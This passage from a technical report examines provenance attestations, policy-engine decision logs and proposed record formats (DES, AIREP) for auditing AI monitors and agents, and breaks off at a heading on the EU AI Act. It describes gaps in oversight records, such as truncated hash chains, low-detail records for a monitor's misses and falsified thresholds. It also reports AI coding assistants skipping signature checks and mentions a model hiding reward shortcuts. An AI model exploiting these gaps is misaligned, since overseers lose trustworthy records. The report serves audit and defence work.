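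SCITT, an architecture that the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9943, extends the idea to signed statements about any product. An issuer submits a statement to a transparency service, which checks it against the service's registration policy and adds it to a log. The service returns a signed receipt, which the issuer can send with the statement so that a customer can verify the entry without contacting the service.

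A company could log the digest of each gate decision in this way, which would expose any later rewriting while keeping the contents private. But the log wouldn't preserve the policy, so it wouldn't help the investigator with the 39-day-old scan. Publication is also permanent, and Sigstore's certificates name the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag, which a company may not want to reveal for an unreleased model.

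### How many packages carry provenance

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) dates npm's provenance attestations to 2023 and PyPI's to 2024. Both registries offer trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts a release from a registered build workflow without requiring a maintainer's password or token. npm packages published this way have received provenance automatically since July 2025, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 of its projects use trusted publishing.

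Estimates of how common provenance is differ by a factor of more than 20, mainly because they cover different packages:

| Registry | What the figure covers | Share with provenance or another attestation |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Popular packages with regular releases, 2024–2026 (Santos-Grueiro) | 51.4 per cent |
| npm | Randomly chosen packages with regular releases, 2024–2026 (Santos-Grueiro) | 25.9 per cent |
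| PyPI | All uploads in 2025 (PyPI) | 17 per cent |
| npm, PyPI, Crates.io and RubyGems | Latest release of each package, 2026 (Solarin and colleagues) | 2.0 to 6.6 per cent, depending on the registry |

Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. In one sample of five registries, about one in seven of the random candidates met that condition. Registries contain many packages that nobody has updated for years, and these lower the figure from Solarin and colleagues. Users will often find provenance for popular packages, but probably not for old or obscure ones.

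### How often anyone checks

PyPI verifies each attestation when it receives the file. PyPI introduced this rule after finding that neither it nor users could verify many of the older signatures that maintainers had uploaded. Users can repeat the check with a separate command-line tool, which PyPI's *Consuming attestations* describes. On npm, users run `npm audit signatures`, as Adventures in Nodeland explains. PyPI's review of 2025 gives the share of uploads with an attestation but not how many users checked one.

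The evidence is better for AI coding assistants, which now install much of this software. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) asked assistants to install six research programs in 1,920 trials. The trials used three models, with and without a request for approval before each command. Some copies of the programs had valid signatures or attestations, some had ones from the wrong signer, and others had none. Shan scored the trials from logs of what the assistants did, ignoring what they said they had done.

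The assistants opened a signature, attestation or similar file before installing in only nine trials, and they never ran a command to verify one, even when the signature came from the wrong identity. In a smaller set of extra trials, the most capable model Shan tested also verified nothing, despite its higher cost of about a dollar per trial. The assistants were installing unfamiliar research programs from a local copy, so the results might differ for a popular npm package. But Shan seems right to conclude that the surrounding software should do the checking, because it can run the same command every time.

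Agents don't often write such checks for others either. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 changes that AI agents made to files that automate building, testing and releasing software. Only 23 mentioned a tool for verifying signatures, and none of those 23 removed or weakened the verification.

Some developers have automated a simpler check with pnpm, a program that installs npm packages. An optional setting blocks a release if it has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that use this setting. It blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of one harmless release, semver 6.3.1. A maintainer had published that security fix by hand, without the provenance that other releases carried.

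The verdict also depends on the version of pnpm. Santos-Grueiro tested two versions on 997 recently updated packages on the same day. The newer version, which ranks the evidence differently, installed five packages that the older one refused and failed on seven that the older one installed. A record of such a decision therefore needs to include the verifier's version, and a later version of SLSA's specification added a field for it.

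### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and all of them carried valid provenance. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reconstructs the attack.

The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and one of the project's automated workflows ran it with the project's own access rights before anyone had approved it. The code planted malicious files in a cache of downloaded packages that several workflows shared. When the genuine release workflow later loaded the cache, the planted code read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory. The attacker used the token to publish to npm and to sign through Sigstore. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the attacker published two credential-stealing versions of each package a few minutes apart.

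The attestations correctly named the builder, the repository and the release workflow. A verifier that applied the first three rules of the invented policy to one of these files would have returned PASSED, and an embedded copy of the policy would only have confirmed that this verdict was correct under the rules. Provenance records where a file came from, but it can't show that the code was harmless or that the maintainers meant to release it.

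The SLSA project argues that a stricter build service would have stopped this attack. npm's provenance meets Build Level 2, which requires a hosted service and authenticated provenance. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot plant files in another's cache or access the signing key. But Level 3 doesn't cover the careless workflow setting that let the attacker in, and it wouldn't help if a maintainer approved malicious source code.

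The attestations didn't record the clearest warning, the "failure" status of both workflow runs that published the malicious files. The runs failed because a test had detected a problem, but the planted code had already uploaded the files. SLSA's standard tools don't check a run's status. An alert for any release from a failed run could have exposed the attack within minutes.

The TanStack attack wasn't unique. In npm's malware advisories up to September 2026, Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had released through the projects' own trusted publishers.

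Provenance helped investigators more in an earlier attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. Attackers published two malicious versions through the project's own workflow and later uploaded two more with an unrevoked token. Only the first two could carry the workflow's attestation. In *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, Martin-Jones credits trusted publishing and attestations with letting responders audit the malicious activity during and after the attack.

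An independent rebuild could reveal tampering that provenance misses. Building TanStack's packages from the public source on a clean machine would have produced different files from the malicious ones. But Solarin and colleagues found that many untampered packages also differ when rebuilt, so a mismatch is often a false alarm.

### Signed models and bills of materials

Developers can sign an AI model in much the same way as a software package. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool computes a digest of each file in the model, including the weights, and signs the list of digests. A company that downloads the model can then check that nobody has replaced a file since the developer signed it.

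A signed list from the developer would strengthen the records in the earlier examples, which identify a monitor's model only by digest. A reader could use the list to connect that digest to a named model and its publisher. But the signature covers the finished files and not the training, so a model that had learned to hide its shortcuts because the reward code received its reasoning would also have a valid signature.

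A bill of materials adds some of that history. For ordinary software, it lists a program's components, and Shan notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires one in a machine-readable format. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and their datasets. A release gate could record the digest of such a list to help a later investigator check for data contamination. The developer would still have to keep the datasets, because the list doesn't contain them.

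Perhaps few projects provide the information. In earlier work, Shan checked 30 supercomputing and quantum-computing projects by hand and found that two had signed releases, one had an attestation and none had a bill of materials.

A model developer's declarations are also harder to check. An outsider can at least try to rebuild a package's file, but retraining a large model could cost many millions of dollars, and small rounding differences between chips would probably produce different weights anyway. If a developer leaves a dataset off the list, the signature still verifies, and an outsider has no rebuilt copy to compare with the original.

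## Policy engines: the Open Policy Agent decision log

A software release needs one verdict from a verifier, but the running software may need thousands of small verdicts a second, such as whether a user may open a file. Many companies leave these to a policy engine, a program that makes such decisions from written rules and data. Because the rules are in one place, a company can change them without rewriting every program that depends on them.

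Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine. In one of OPA's own examples, only a clinic's veterinarians may read pet profiles. When somebody requests a profile, the clinic's software sends OPA the person's roles, the operation and the profile's address. OPA applies the rule and returns "true" or "false". The clinic's software must enforce the answer, because OPA doesn't block anything itself. An AI agent's harness can query OPA in the same way before each action.

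Thousands of organisations rely on OPA, according to Open Policy Agent's *OPA 1.0 is coming. Here's what you need to know*. OPA can log every decision it makes, so it is an example of per-decision records in everyday use.

### What an entry contains

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* gives a sample entry. Shortened and rearranged, it is:

```
decision_id   4ca636c1...
timestamp     2018-01-01T00:00:00Z
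labels        my-example-app, OPA version v1.19.0
path          http/example/authz/allow
bundles       authz, revision W3sibCI6InN5cy9j...
input         method GET, path /salary/bob
requested_by  address of the calling program
result        true
```

Open Policy Agent (OPA) also returns the `decision_id` to the program that requested the decision, so the program can save it with its own records. The first `path` identifies the rule. A bundle is an archive file of rules and data, and its revision identifies the version in force. A log entry can include performance timings and identifiers that link it to other systems' logs. Since May 2026, OPA has also added to the entry any labels that engineers gave to the rules that succeeded.

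The input is whatever the calling program sent. In the sample, OPA allowed a request to read Bob's salary, but the entry doesn't identify who made it. If the rule had depended on who was asking, the program would have had to send the person's name or role, and the entry would contain it.

This is a referenced record with a weak reference. The revision is ordinary text encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, though it looks like a digest. It decodes to text containing the name "sys/catalog" and the number 4071. Whoever prepares the bundle chooses the revision, so two different bundles could have the same one by mistake. An operator can prevent this by using a Git commit identifier, which changes whenever the files do.

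Embedding the bundle in every log entry would waste a great deal of storage in a busy service. The sample entry takes about 400 bytes, so a service making 1,000 decisions a second would write roughly 35 gigabytes a day before compression. A sample report in the documentation lists a 1-megabyte bundle, and copying it into every entry would add about 90 terabytes a day. Archiving each new bundle once would take 10 megabytes on a day with ten rule changes.

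### Replaying a deletion

Suppose an insurer lets an AI agent delete old claim files overnight. The harness asks OPA before each deletion, and OPA applies this simplified rule:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.operation == "delete"
    input.agent in data.cleanup_agents
    night(time.now_ns())
    not held(case_number(input.file))
}
```

The insurer's engineers wrote the functions `night`, `held` and `case_number`. The `held` function queries the legal department's server for a list of cases whose files the insurer must keep. OPA returns "true" only if all four conditions are met.

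At 05:58 on 14 April 2026, the agent requests permission to delete a file from case 2291, and OPA returns "true". At 09:30 the legal department puts the case on hold. In September a court asks why the file is gone, and an engineer reruns the rule one afternoon with the same input. OPA now returns "false" because it isn't night and because case 2291 is on the hold list, so it appears to have allowed a deletion that its rules prohibited.

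To prevent this, OPA can save the results of calls whose answers vary, in a field named `nd_builtin_cache` ("nd" stands for non-deterministic). For the deletion, it would contain:

```
time.now_ns   05:58:40, 14 April 2026
http.send     legal holds: 1874, 2016, 2250
```

A replay that uses these values gives "true" again. The entry's timestamp could nearly have replaced the saved clock value, but only the saved list shows that case 2291 wasn't on hold when OPA answered. If the legal department's server keeps no history, nobody can recover that list later unless it was saved at the time. Open Policy Agent's *Configuration* lists the feature as off by default.

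The engineer also needs the bundle, which may be incomplete because Open Policy Agent lets operators load extra data from outside it. If the list of clean-up agents is loaded that way, the bundle's revision doesn't cover it and the insurer has to archive the list separately.

A decision can also depend on the version of OPA. The May 2026 release began enforcing text patterns in two functions that check data against a schema (a description of the form the data should take). A rule that uses one of these functions could therefore reject an input that it accepted under an earlier version.

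Styra, which sells management software for OPA, added a way to replay a decision from its log entry (Styra, 2025). A replay tests only OPA's answer, so the insurer needs the agent's own log, ideally with the same `decision_id`, to show that the agent then deleted the file.

### Masking and dropping

Inputs often contain secrets. Before OPA sends an entry to the log server, it can apply a masking rule that lists fields to remove. In the documentation's example, a program's query about a user includes the user's password. The rule returns `/input/password`, so OPA deletes that field and adds its path to a list called `erased`. OPA can also replace a value, for example with "REDACTED", and list the field under `masked`. Styra has a default rule that removes all the data in Kubernetes Secrets, which typically hold passwords and keys.

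These lists aren't perfect evidence of what the input contained. The documentation's example lists a social security number as erased, although the sample request has none and the same page explains that OPA ignores missing fields. An operator can also write a rule that inserts "REDACTED" whether or not there was a value to hide.

Masking rules can change only the input, the result and the saved results of calls whose output can vary. They can't remove the timestamp or the revision, which helps auditors. But they also can't remove HTTP headers that an operator has chosen to log, so the operator must not log any header that carries a password or access token.

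Erasing a field affects replay only if the rule used it. The insurer might erase `input.file` because file names contain customers' names. `case_number` then has no input, so the whole rule fails and a replay gives "false" for every file. If the insurer has adopted the meaning of "not" that OPA introduced in May 2026, the last condition succeeds instead and a replay gives "true" for every file. Neither result shows what the original decision was, so a reader has to check `erased` before trusting a replay.

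The operator could replace the file name with its digest, but then auditors couldn't read the name. Solozobov recommends encrypting inputs that auditors will need to read. A simpler solution in this case is for the harness to send OPA the case number instead of the file name.

A drop rule discards the entire entry. One example in the documentation discards the entries for all requests that OPA allowed to Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs. Another keeps only entries for requests to delete or alter something. The second would suit the oversight of AI agents better, because the actions OPA allows are the ones that can do damage. The log doesn't mark where a drop rule removed an entry, but a reader with the archived rule can work out which kinds of entry should be missing.

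### Entries lost under load

Open Policy Agent (OPA) holds log entries in memory and by default uploads them every five to ten minutes. If the log server returns an error, OPA keeps the batch and tries again, but a crash destroys any entries it hasn't sent. In January 2026, OPA added an option to send each batch as soon as it is full, which leaves fewer entries at risk.

The default buffer has no size limit, so a long outage of the log server could use up the machine's memory. An operator can set a limit in bytes, and OPA then discards the oldest entries when the buffer is full. The operator can instead limit the number of entries per second, and OPA discards the excess.

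The default buffer can also slow OPA's answers under heavy load. In 2025 Open Policy Agent introduced a faster buffer that limits the number of entries instead of their size. The documentation lists the new buffer's default limit as 10,000 entries in one column of a table and 100 in the next. With uploads every five minutes, a buffer of 10,000 entries would overflow at more than about 33 decisions a second, and a buffer of 100 would overflow at more than one decision every three seconds.

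Bugs can also cause losses. In January 2026, *open-policy-agent/opa v1.12.3* fixed a bug that replaced the buffer's size limit with the upload limit when OPA reloaded its settings. The default upload limit is 32,768 bytes, so a buffer limit of 100 megabytes could have dropped to about 33 kilobytes.

OPA counts lost log data in a separate report. Open Policy Agent's *Status* gives a sample report with two dropped entries and one entry that lost its saved results. An auditor with both the report and the log can tell how many entries are missing, but not which ones. Before Open Policy Agent's *v0.51.0*, OPA did not count entries lost to buffer limits.

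An entry can also arrive without the values needed for replay. OPA removes the saved results if they push the compressed entry over the upload limit, then sends the rest. It does this because a web server's reply can be any length. A hold list of 10,000 random ten-digit case numbers would probably exceed the default limit, so the insurer would have to raise it.

According to Styra's *Decision Logs Configuration*, the company's commercial version of OPA can keep waiting log entries on disk, or hold up to 500 megabytes of them in memory and then slow down the programs requesting decisions. For an agent that deletes files, a delay is better than a permission that nobody can trace, though a busy website might prefer to lose a few entries.

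### What is missing for AI oversight

Solozobov compares OPA's log with the Decision Event Schema, Solozobov's own proposed format for automated decisions, and finds several gaps. Operators can fill some of them:

| No standard field for | What an operator can do |
|---|---|
| An AI model's version and confidence | Have the calling program include them in the input |
| The origin and version of each input | Include them too, though OPA can't check them |
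| A person overriding the decision | Log the override separately under the same `decision_id` |
| Protection against tampering | Have the log server sign or chain entries when they arrive |

In April 2026 Open Policy Agent also began to accept custom metadata with a request and copy it into the log. The metadata could include a model's version, but the version is more useful in the input, where a rule can refuse requests that rely on an outdated model. Either way, teams may give the field different names, such as `model` or `monitor_version`, and a standard field would save auditors from having to learn each team's names.

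Open Policy Agent's *opa-sign* describes a command that signs a bundle of rules together with the digests of its files, and OPA can check that signature when it downloads the bundle. OPA has no equivalent for its log entries, and a hash chain on the log server wouldn't protect them while they wait in OPA's memory.

Solozobov's comparison also gives OPA no credit for recording links between systems, which seems slightly harsh. The log has trace identifiers, and Open Policy Agent's *Monitoring* describes how OPA can also add the `decision_id` to traces, which are records of a request's path from one program to the next. An investigator could use these identifiers to connect an agent's request with OPA's answer, although they don't show how one system used the other's output.

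### When the monitor is a language model

Engineers can replay OPA's decisions exactly, whereas a language model may score the same conversation differently each time. A company can still use OPA to decide what to do with the score.

OPA would request the score from the monitor, just as it requested the list of legal holds. It would then apply a rule that stops the conversation if the score is 0.80 or above. With saving switched on, the log would contain the chat monitor's score of 0.78 and the archived bundle would contain the threshold, so anyone with both could repeat the comparison. The company could also apply a threshold of 0.75 to a month of saved scores and count how many more conversations the lower threshold would have stopped.

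The score itself is much harder to check. Solozobov accepts that a log can record a neural network's inputs and outputs, but not how the network got from one to the other. A reader can see from the insurer's deletion rule why OPA allowed the deletion, but can't tell even from the monitor's full prompt why the score was 0.78 and not 0.85. To see what affects the score, they would have to run the monitor many times on the same conversation, perhaps removing one message at a time.

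Masking is also riskier when the monitor is a language model. An engineer can read an OPA rule, see that it never uses the password, and safely erase the password from the log. A language model reads the whole conversation, so even removing a customer's name could move the score from 0.80 to 0.79. A company that wants to rerun its monitor therefore needs the original text, which it can keep in a restricted archive with a deletion date while putting only a digest in the log.

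## Two proposed record formats for AI decisions: DES and AIREP

Open Policy Agent's decision log has no standard place for an AI model's version, a person's override or protection against tampering. Two formats proposed in 2026 would fill some of those gaps. The Decision Event Schema (DES), which Solozobov published in April, gathers everything about a decision into one record. AIREP, by Abak, uses separate records for the decision and for what happened afterwards. In a competing proposal, *Judgment Event Protocol (JEP)*, Wang (2026) describes another signed log format, with four kinds of event.

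### The Decision Event Schema

When a bank's software blocks a payment, the records of that decision usually end up in several places. The program that runs the model logs the model's version and score, the policy engine logs the rule, a monitoring tool logs which systems exchanged data, and the approvals are in governance documents. Solozobov calls this the Fragmented Trace Problem. An investigator has to match up records that nobody designed to fit together.

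Solozobov examined more than 25 existing formats and found none that covers the model, the rules, the links between systems, and governance together. This result depends partly on the method, which excluded any format without a published list of fields and therefore excluded companies' private formats. One test in the comparison with Open Policy Agent's log is whether a format matches its fields to the ways evidence decays, which is DES's own design principle, but the log does have the omissions that the comparison identifies.

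DES has six groups of fields, and ten fields are compulsory. One is the version of DES itself, and the other nine belong to the groups:

| Field group | What it holds | Compulsory fields |
|---|---|---|
| `decision_context` | Inputs with their sources and versions; a digest of the configuration | Decision identifier; type of decision |
| `decision_logic` | The model, rules or policy used, and how their results were combined | Kind of logic; output |
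| `decision_boundary` | Other systems that fed into the decision or used it | None |
| `decision_quality_indicators` | Confidence, age and completeness of the data, level of risk | None |
| `human_override_record` | Who changed the decision, when and why | Whether anyone did |
| `temporal_metadata` | Time, order, signature, how long to keep the record | Time; sequence number; hash chain; tier |

If a person overrides the software, the record must also give the original output, the new output, the time of the override, the reason and a pseudonym for the person. An optional field records how long the person took. An override after two seconds might mean that the person didn't read the case.

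DES requires later facts to go into a separate record, because any edit to a record that the software has sealed into the hash chain would show up when somebody checks the chain. If a bank learns in May that a payment it allowed in March was fraudulent, it adds a new record that refers to the old one.

The tier shows how much of the schema the software filled in. A lightweight record holds little beyond the required fields and takes about 200 to 500 bytes. A "sampled" record adds the inputs and a short account of the logic, and takes 2 to 5 kilobytes. A full record has all six groups and takes 5 to 20 kilobytes. Solozobov intends the sampled tier for decisions that cross a threshold or raise some other warning, not for a random sample.

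Every record includes its tier, so an auditor who finds no inputs in a lightweight record can tell that the company chose to leave them out and that they aren't missing because of a fault.

### Estimated and measured speeds

Solozobov estimated how fast a system could write these records by taking published speeds for tamper-evident logs and reducing them to allow for larger records. The assumption is that lightweight records slow a log down by a factor of 2 to 5 and full records by a factor of 10 to 50. Three of the results, in records per second, are:

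| Protection | Published speed | Lightweight (estimate) | Full (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain, one worker | 130 | 25–65 | 3–13 |
| Merkle tree | 12,000 in bursts | 3,000–6,000 | 300–1,000 |
| Protected area of a processor | Over 1 million | 200,000–500,000 | 20,000–100,000 |

Solozobov describes these figures as extrapolations and plans a benchmark. They are a main reason the design has tiers. A company that makes 10 million decisions a day averages 116 a second. By these estimates, one worker with a hash chain couldn't keep up with that rate even if it wrote only lightweight records.

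The hash chain estimate is probably much too low. Its starting figure of 130 comes from *Faramesh* and covers the whole process of authorising an agent's action, while computing the digest is only a small part of that process. Faramesh's records are also already structured, so reducing the figure partly counts their size twice, as Solozobov acknowledges. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) measured a median of about 48 microseconds to add a 512-byte record with all its protections, so a single process could write roughly 20,000 records a second.

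Where the software writes a record can affect speed more than the record's size does. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports that an audit write took 39 to 56 microseconds in memory but 6.34 milliseconds, over 100 times as long, in a product that wrote to a database. At that speed, one process could write about 158 records a second, barely enough for 10 million a day.

For an AI agent, even the slower write is a short delay. Rounds in the in-memory test typically took 4.6 to 29.2 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the model, and the checks and audit write never took more than 0.008 per cent of that time. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports about 2.7 milliseconds of added time per execution, which lengthened a minimal task by 65.9 per cent and a batch of 50 parallel calls by 4.4 per cent.

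These tests don't show whether the estimate for full records is right. *CascadeLedger* (2026) measured a median of 0.24 milliseconds to record 1,168 bytes per request, but that is still far smaller than a full DES record, which takes 5 to 20 kilobytes. Recording was about 3.6 times as fast as replaying a single trace, though replay can be done later, when somebody needs it.

### AIREP's four kinds of record

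"The system stopped the agent" can mean that a monitor decided against the agent, that the order to stop arrived, that a program carried out the order, or that the agent actually stopped. Abak designed AIREP to distinguish these events. OpenAI's alerts show why this is useful, because their `request_paused` field confirms that OpenAI registered a block but not that the agent stopped.

In the invented case of the accounting firm whose agent was moving invoices, AIREP's four kinds of record might report this:

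| Kind of record | What it would report | Who could write it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The monitor ruled that the transfer should stop | OpenAI |
| Control | The agent's harness received the order | The firm |
| Execution | The harness ended the transfer | The firm |
| Effect | No more invoices arrived | The new storage provider |

If the Execution record is missing, an auditor can't conclude that the transfer continued, because the harness may have stopped the agent and failed to report it. The auditor also needs a separate list of the affected programs to check whether each one received an order, since AIREP's software compares only the records it receives.

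Abak tried the scheme on the approval system of Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research. The test used 11 artificial scenarios and produced 31 records. In one, a person approved an action that the software never sent. In another, the action that ran differed from the one approved. An ordinary log might record both cases only as "approved".

Each record also includes a description of its limits. In Abak's first published example, a system releases a model's output after two checks. The record lists the checks under "covers" and includes a note under "does not cover" that nobody has verified whether the model's stated reasoning was faithful.

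### What the assurance classes establish

AIREP sorts records into three assurance classes, depending on whether a verifier can confirm that a record is intact, who produced it and whether it is current. A record is "Authenticated" if the verifier accepts that the signing key belongs to the named producer and has not been revoked. It is "Witnessed" if an accepted outside party has also signed the state of the log, so that a later reader can detect an old copy or a missing ending.

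The witness is needed because a hash chain can't reveal that somebody has cut off its last record. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, deleted one record at random from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The bare chain revealed 88.2 per cent of the deletions, and adding a signed copy of the newest digest revealed all of them. The bare chain's rate was that low because the test logs were short. In a long log, a random deletion would almost never hit the last record, but somebody hiding a recent mistake would choose which record to delete.

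None of the classes guarantees that a report is true, as Abak acknowledges. A chat monitor that applied a threshold of 0.85 but recorded 0.80 could still produce a record in the highest class. The witness would confirm only that the record existed by a certain time. A dishonest witness could even sign conflicting versions for different readers, though public transparency logs help outsiders detect this.

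Joel Hillier, of the company Certisyn, wrote an independent program to verify AIREP records and ran it on 18 test cases. Its output matched the expected result in 17. In the other case, the signing key had been revoked, so the program stopped and reported that it had not evaluated the signature, but the expected result was that the signature passed. Abak attributes the mismatch to a mistake in the expected results. The trial was not blind, because Hillier had the expected results beforehand, but it tested whether an outsider could build a verifier from the specification.

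An earlier outside attempt was perhaps more informative. Emek Can Doğru wrote a program that produces AIREP records and found that version 0.1 was ambiguous about which bytes the signature covers, so two companies could both have followed the specification and still rejected each other's records. Version 0.2 specifies the exact bytes. Doğru worked with version 0.1 and Hillier with version 0.2, so their results don't show that one outsider's records would pass another's checks.

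Abak reports no tests of speed, storage growth or many programs writing at once. A company considering AIREP for a busy monitor would have to measure all of these.

### Configurations kept outside the record

A record can satisfy a format and still lack what its reader needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) uses 64 artificial cases, many with deliberately damaged evidence. A simple check that accepted any record matching its schema wrongly reported sufficient evidence in 75 per cent of the cases. A second check, which looked for each required fact separately, never made that mistake, but its average accuracy was 56.25 per cent. Solozobov wrote both the cases and the rules for the correct answers, so the 75 per cent isn't an estimate of how often real records fall short.

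The chat monitor's verdict of 3 March shows the same problem in DES. A full record of it, shortened, might be:

```
decision_id          d-48213
configuration_hash   c83a...
logic_type           hybrid
model_inference      chat-monitor, prediction 0.78
rule_path            stop-rule, version 12, no_match
output               continue
threshold_alerts     none
override_occurred    false
event_timestamp      2025-03-03 14:07:22 UTC
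evidence_tier        full
```

This record is better than the minimal one. The `no_match` result shows that the stop rule ran and didn't apply, so a fault probably didn't keep the monitor from acting. But the record omits the threshold of 0.80, because the `threshold_alerts` field lists only thresholds that a score has crossed, and 0.78 crossed none. To check the verdict, the reader needs version 12 of the rule or the configuration behind the digest, and DES has no standard field for the location of either.

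Solozobov (2026) agrees in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that such a record needs the threshold. In the paper's example, a payment with a risk score of 0.72 passes because the limit for review is 0.75. In the paper's ratings, Solozobov treats the `decision_boundary` group as the place for thresholds, but in the schema that group describes links between systems. DES allows a company to list the threshold as an input but doesn't require it.

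Abak's sample record refers to its policy by an address, `policy://safety/v1`, and a version, "p1". AIREP allows a digest beside the address, but the sample has none, so a reader couldn't tell whether somebody had since edited the policy. Abak acknowledges that AIREP doesn't require a copy of the policy sufficient to repeat an old decision. AIREP's "record-bound replay" recomputes the record's digests and checks the links in the chain, but doesn't apply the policy again.

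*Faramesh* makes a stronger claim, that decision records alone are enough to evaluate a decision again. But according to Solozobov, each record holds a digest of the action, a digest of the system's state and the policy version. An auditor can't apply a rule to a digest, so they would still need to get the action, the state and the policy from somewhere else.

Tallam's architecture comes closer to the embedded design. It has one part that decides what an agent may do and four that enforce the decision on the network, in identity systems, on devices and in data stores. The evidence record identifies everyone who delegated authority to the agent. It also contains the decision, the policy clauses behind it, a report from each enforcing part, links to related records and a signature. Tallam requires each record to be "self-describing", so that an auditor can still interpret it if the surrounding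 records are lost.

Even so, the record has no field for session history, which replay needs because the decision procedure takes it as an input. Tallam's rules can depend on what happened earlier in a session. For example, a rule might forbid an agent to write to a shared folder after it has read a finance document. An auditor with only the record of the blocked write would have the clause but not the earlier reading that triggered it. Tallam also leaves storage and retention to each company.

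The most useful compromise may be to copy only the values used in a decision. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that does this for insurance and payments. In its example, an agent approves a $4,800 claim under a rule that lets it approve anything below $5,000. The record lists the value and version of each fact and threshold used in the decision. When a new estimate raises the claim to $7,200, the software detects the changed input and holds the payment for a senior reviewer.

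A reader of that record can compare $4,800 with $5,000 without consulting an archive. To repeat the whole decision, the reader still needs the exact versions of the policy and the other rules, because the record contains only the relevant values from them.

### Storage for 10 million decisions a day

Suppose a company's monitors make 10 million decisions a day, and its engineers change the configuration 20 times a day. The configuration, including its prompts and rules, takes up 50 kilobytes.

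| What the company stores | Size | Copies a day | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight records | 500 bytes | 10 million | 5 GB |
| Full DES records | 20 KB | 10 million | 200 GB |
| The configuration, copied into every record | 50 KB | 10 million | 500 GB |
| The configuration, stored once per version | 50 KB | 20 | 1 MB |

Each version governs 500,000 decisions on average, so copying it into every record takes 500,000 times the space of storing it once. The copies add 500 gigabytes to the records but contain no more information about the configuration than the 1 megabyte does.

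Using different tiers would also cut storage from 200 gigabytes a day to 5.6 if 99 per cent of the records are lightweight, 0.9 per cent are sampled at 5 kilobytes and 0.1 per cent are full. Adding only the threshold and the comparison to each record, at perhaps 100 bytes, would take another gigabyte a day.

Embedding the whole configuration in each record is wasteful but may be affordable. After a year, the copies would fill about 183 terabytes. At a hypothetical price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would then cost about $3,650 a month, plus backups and searches. Compression would greatly reduce the storage needed because the copies are identical. But if the storage system replaces them with pointers to a single copy, the records again depend on one file.

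That dependence is the drawback of the 1-megabyte option. If the archive loses one version of the configuration, about 500,000 decisions lose their threshold, prompt and rules, whereas damage to a record that embeds its own configuration affects only one decision.

A company can reduce the risk of loss by keeping ten copies of the day's configurations, which take only 10 megabytes in total. It could keep one copy with an outside auditor. It could also refuse to use a new configuration until the archive confirms that it holds a file with the right digest. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies a similar principle, called failing closed, in a service that checks agents' actions. The company would need to check the archive only 20 times a day, because it would check only when the configuration changes.

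The inputs are harder to store this way, because most conversations and claims occur only once. The small record sizes in *Proof of Execution* and *CascadeLedger* exclude this material, which both designs store elsewhere. DES recommends recording personal data as digests, although someone may be able to guess a short or predictable value from its digest. Solozobov suggests instead encrypting each person's data with a separate key. The company can later destroy that key to make the person's data unreadable without breaking the hash chain, but then nobody can fully check decisions that used the data.

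### Who chooses the tier

Solozobov leaves the choice of tier to the deployer, the company that runs the system, subject to legal requirements. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, Solozobov advises using at least the sampled tier for every decision and the full tier after a warning or a person's override. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work similarly for AI agents. Developers build logging that can capture inputs, actions and reasoning, and deployers configure it for their circumstances.

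The deployer knows best which decisions could do damage, but it has an incentive to record less detail. It pays for the storage, and a detailed record may later help somebody prove that it made a mistake. Naming the tier in each record doesn't resolve this conflict of interest, because an auditor who reads "lightweight" can't tell whether the deployer's own policy called for a full record. The rule for choosing tiers is part of the configuration, so the deployer should archive it with the rest.

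Even an honest deployer has to choose how much to record before knowing which decisions will matter. The conversation that scored 0.78 didn't cross the threshold of 0.80 or raise any other warning, so under Solozobov's scheme it could easily have received a lightweight record. That record would give the outcome as "continue" but contain neither the score nor the configuration digest. When the customer complained a year later, even a perfect archive wouldn't supply the score. The time of the decision could identify the configuration if only one was in use, but not if the company was trying a new version on some of its users.

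If the risk score determines the tier, the monitor's misses receive the least detailed records, because it gave them low risk scores. Misses are also less likely to be noticed quickly. A user whose harmless conversation is stopped may complain immediately, and a person may review the case, but when the monitor misses a dangerous conversation, usually nothing happens at first. Solozobov describes a payment that scored 0.62 for risk because the data was out of date, when correct data would have given 0.85. Its record looks the same as that of an honest payment.

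Including the score and the configuration digest in every lightweight record would add about 100 bytes to each, or another gigabyte a day in the example. A reader with the archive could then check whether the monitor had followed its rule, but not whether the score was right.

The company could also keep full records for a random 1 per cent of decisions, whatever their scores. At 20 kilobytes each, these 100,000 records would take 2 gigabytes a day. If out-of-date data affected one decision in 1,000, the sample would include about 100 of the 10,000 affected decisions, enough for an investigator to look for a pattern. The sample would seldom help a particular customer, whose decision would have only a 1 per cent chance of being included.

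For those customers, the company could write a full record of every decision and reduce it to a lightweight one after the complaint period. With a period of 90 days, it would hold about 18 terabytes at a time. The customer who complained after a year would still be too late, and the company would hold far more personal data in the meantime.

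## What the law asks to be logged: the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act

A law can set a minimum for what companies record, even when they would rather record little. The EU's AI Act and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both require AI companies to keep records, but neither expressly requires the record of a single gate decision or monitoring verdict to include the configuration and threshold used.

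### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

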